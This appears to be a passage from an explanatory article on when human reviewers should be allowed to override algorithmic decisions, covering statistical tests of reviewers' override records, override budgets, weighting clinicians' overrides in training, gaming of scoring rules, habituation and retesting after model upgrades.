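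An organisation could instead let people override the machine only if their past disagreements with it show that they improve on its decisions. If all mistakes are equally harmful, they have to be right more than half the time. Otherwise, the accuracy they need depends on the direction of the override. At Harbour Loans, refusing someone the model would approve saves €5,000 if the reviewer is right and loses €1,000 if not, so the reviewer needs to be right more than 1 time in 6. Approving someone the model would refuse has the opposite payoffs, so the reviewer needs to be right more than 5 times in 6. A reviewer who is right in 60% of overrides of each kind gains the company an average of €2,600 on each refusal and loses it an average of €1,400 on each approval. That reviewer should be allowed to override the model's approvals but not its refusals.

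Everyone, including people with a poor record of predicting defaults, should still be able to correct clear factual errors, such as a debt recorded under the wrong person's name.

### How many overrides it takes to judge one person

The hard part is measuring anyone's record well enough. Suppose a reviewer is right in 60% of overrides, and the company wants an 80% chance of showing that this is different from 50%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of scored overrides it needs is about:

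n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² = 194

If the company tests only whether the reviewer is better than chance, and not whether they are worse, it needs about 153. The number depends mostly on how good the reviewer really is:

| Share of overrides that are right | Scored overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

If Harbour Loans' twelve reviewers share 10,000 applications a year and override the model in 5% of them, each makes about 42 overrides a year. A reviewer would need more than four years to reach 194, plus the time it takes for loans to default. The typical bail judge made about 110 overrides in the whole study, and nobody could observe the outcome of more than half of them because they were detentions.

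Rankings make the problem worse. Suppose twelve reviewers each have a 50% chance of being right on any override, and the company scores 40 overrides from each. By luck alone, the best reviewer will typically be right about 63% of the time and the worst about 37%. There is about an 82% chance that at least one will score 60% or more. A manager who gives override rights to the top scorer and sends the bottom one for retraining would be acting on differences due entirely to chance.

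Moving each score towards the group's average gives a fairer estimate of accuracy. If reviewers' true accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with 40 overrides each, only about 29% of the gap between a reviewer's score and the average is likely to reflect a real difference in accuracy. The best guess for someone who scored 63% is therefore about 54%.

The company can collect evidence faster if reviewers record an answer before seeing the model's, because it can then score every disagreement, including those where the reviewer ended up deferring. It will still need a default rule for reviewers whose skill it can't yet judge, who will be most of them. The sensible default is whatever works best for the group as a whole. If the group's overrides do harm on average, a reviewer should have to show skill before being allowed to override. If they help on average, a reviewer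 should lose the right to override only after clear evidence of harm.

### A limited budget of overrides

Another option is to limit how many overrides each person may make. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much an override would improve on the standard policy, and should use one only if that gain is at least the value of saving the override for later.

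In the simplest case, there are two weeks and one override. Suppose there is a 50% chance each week that an override would help, and that the gain averages 10 points when it does. An override saved for the second week is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first week only for a gain of at least 5. This threshold rises with the number of weeks left and falls with the number of overrides left. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, for many common distributions of gains, the best rate of overriding depends on the distribution's shape but not on the overall size of the gains. It makes sense to wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, and to use overrides early if most gains are similar.

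The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is more stable and scarcer. When more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to deny it to households that would normally get it. The odds of denial fell by 19% for a typical increase in departures. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

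This fits the idea that people save overrides when housing is scarce, but it also fits many other theories. Staffing or a build-up of difficult cases over the weekend could explain the Monday peak. No algorithm was making recommendations, and nobody had given the caseworkers a fixed budget of overrides. The researchers inferred the standard policy from the caseworkers' own decisions and counted departures from it as overrides. They couldn't observe whether those overrides helped anyone.

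The model also assumes that caseworkers know how much an override would help. If they don't, a budget limits the number of bad overrides but doesn't necessarily improve the rest. It might do so if caseworkers save overrides for cases where they feel sure and their confidence is well calibrated. Baseball's challenge system usefully lets a team keep a challenge that succeeds, but an organisation could copy this only where it learns quickly who was right. In Europe, a strict limit may also conflict with the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override a high-risk system.

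### Training a system on overrides

A system can also learn from overrides, but if it learns equally from everyone, it will also learn from their mistakes. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more weight to overrides by more capable clinicians. In its example, a system correctly recommends a heart-failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians override the recommendation because they have never started a patient on this drug. The system may then learn to stop recommending it. Agreement can be just as misleading, since some clinicians accept nearly every recommendation.

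Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types, according to whether the clinician:

- knows something about the patient that the system doesn't
- disagrees about the same facts
- lacks time or staff
- has to follow a local protocol
- lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only a disagreement about the same facts should directly change what the system considers good treatment. The proposed weight is:

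β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the clinician's choice stronger evidence about which treatment is better. For example, with β₀ = 0.5 and β₁ = 3, an override by a clinician with κ = 1 favours a treatment that is one unit better over one that is one unit worse by about 33 to 1. With κ = 0.1, the ratio is only about 2 to 1.

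Altitude, the company behind the proposal, has not yet published results. The proposal's main difficulty is measuring κ. If the system infers capability from how often clinicians agree with it, it will discount the clinicians who could correct it. Separate tests with known answers would avoid this, but they need enough cases for each clinician in each area, which is the same statistical problem as before.

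### Gaming, habituation and retesting

Any rule that rewards a good override record gives reviewers a reason to override only in obvious cases and defer in difficult ones, where good judgement matters most. Scoring every first answer with the Brier score removes much of this incentive, because deferring no longer keeps a case off the record. Scoring can also change which mistakes people make, as it seems to have done with tennis umpires, so the company should count every type of error.

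Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers, and want the records used only to decide who gets which case. Override rights based on skill can't fully respect that limit, because they depend on individual records. Staff should at least know how the scoring works, see their own results with the margin of error, and be able to contest them.

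A rule about who decides may itself change how people use the machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on personal finance in which an AI withheld its advice on some decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they received, while others tended to accept less. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so better advice can't explain the difference. If a company tests its staff with advice on every case and then starts withholding some, it can't assume the staff will use the remaining advice as they did in the test.

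People also change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed this. They propose measuring the effect of a person's first use separately from the change that comes with habit. If a tool raises accuracy by 6 points at first and by 2 points a year later, habit has reduced the gain by 4 points. They would measure this change, and any loss of skill when the tool is taken away, by having people start and stop using it at different, randomly chosen times.

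Each of these results applies only to the version of the AI that was tested. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking system, the best rule would send people far fewer statements and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. A reviewer who is right in 60% of disagreements with an old model may be right in far fewer with a new one, so their record against the old model no longer justifies letting them override the AI.

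The company doesn't have to repeat all its testing if it has kept the answers reviewers gave before seeing the old model's. It can run the new model on the same cases, provided they weren't in its training data, and compare its answers with each reviewer's to see where they differ and which are right. It still needs a new trial to learn how reviewers respond to the new model's advice.
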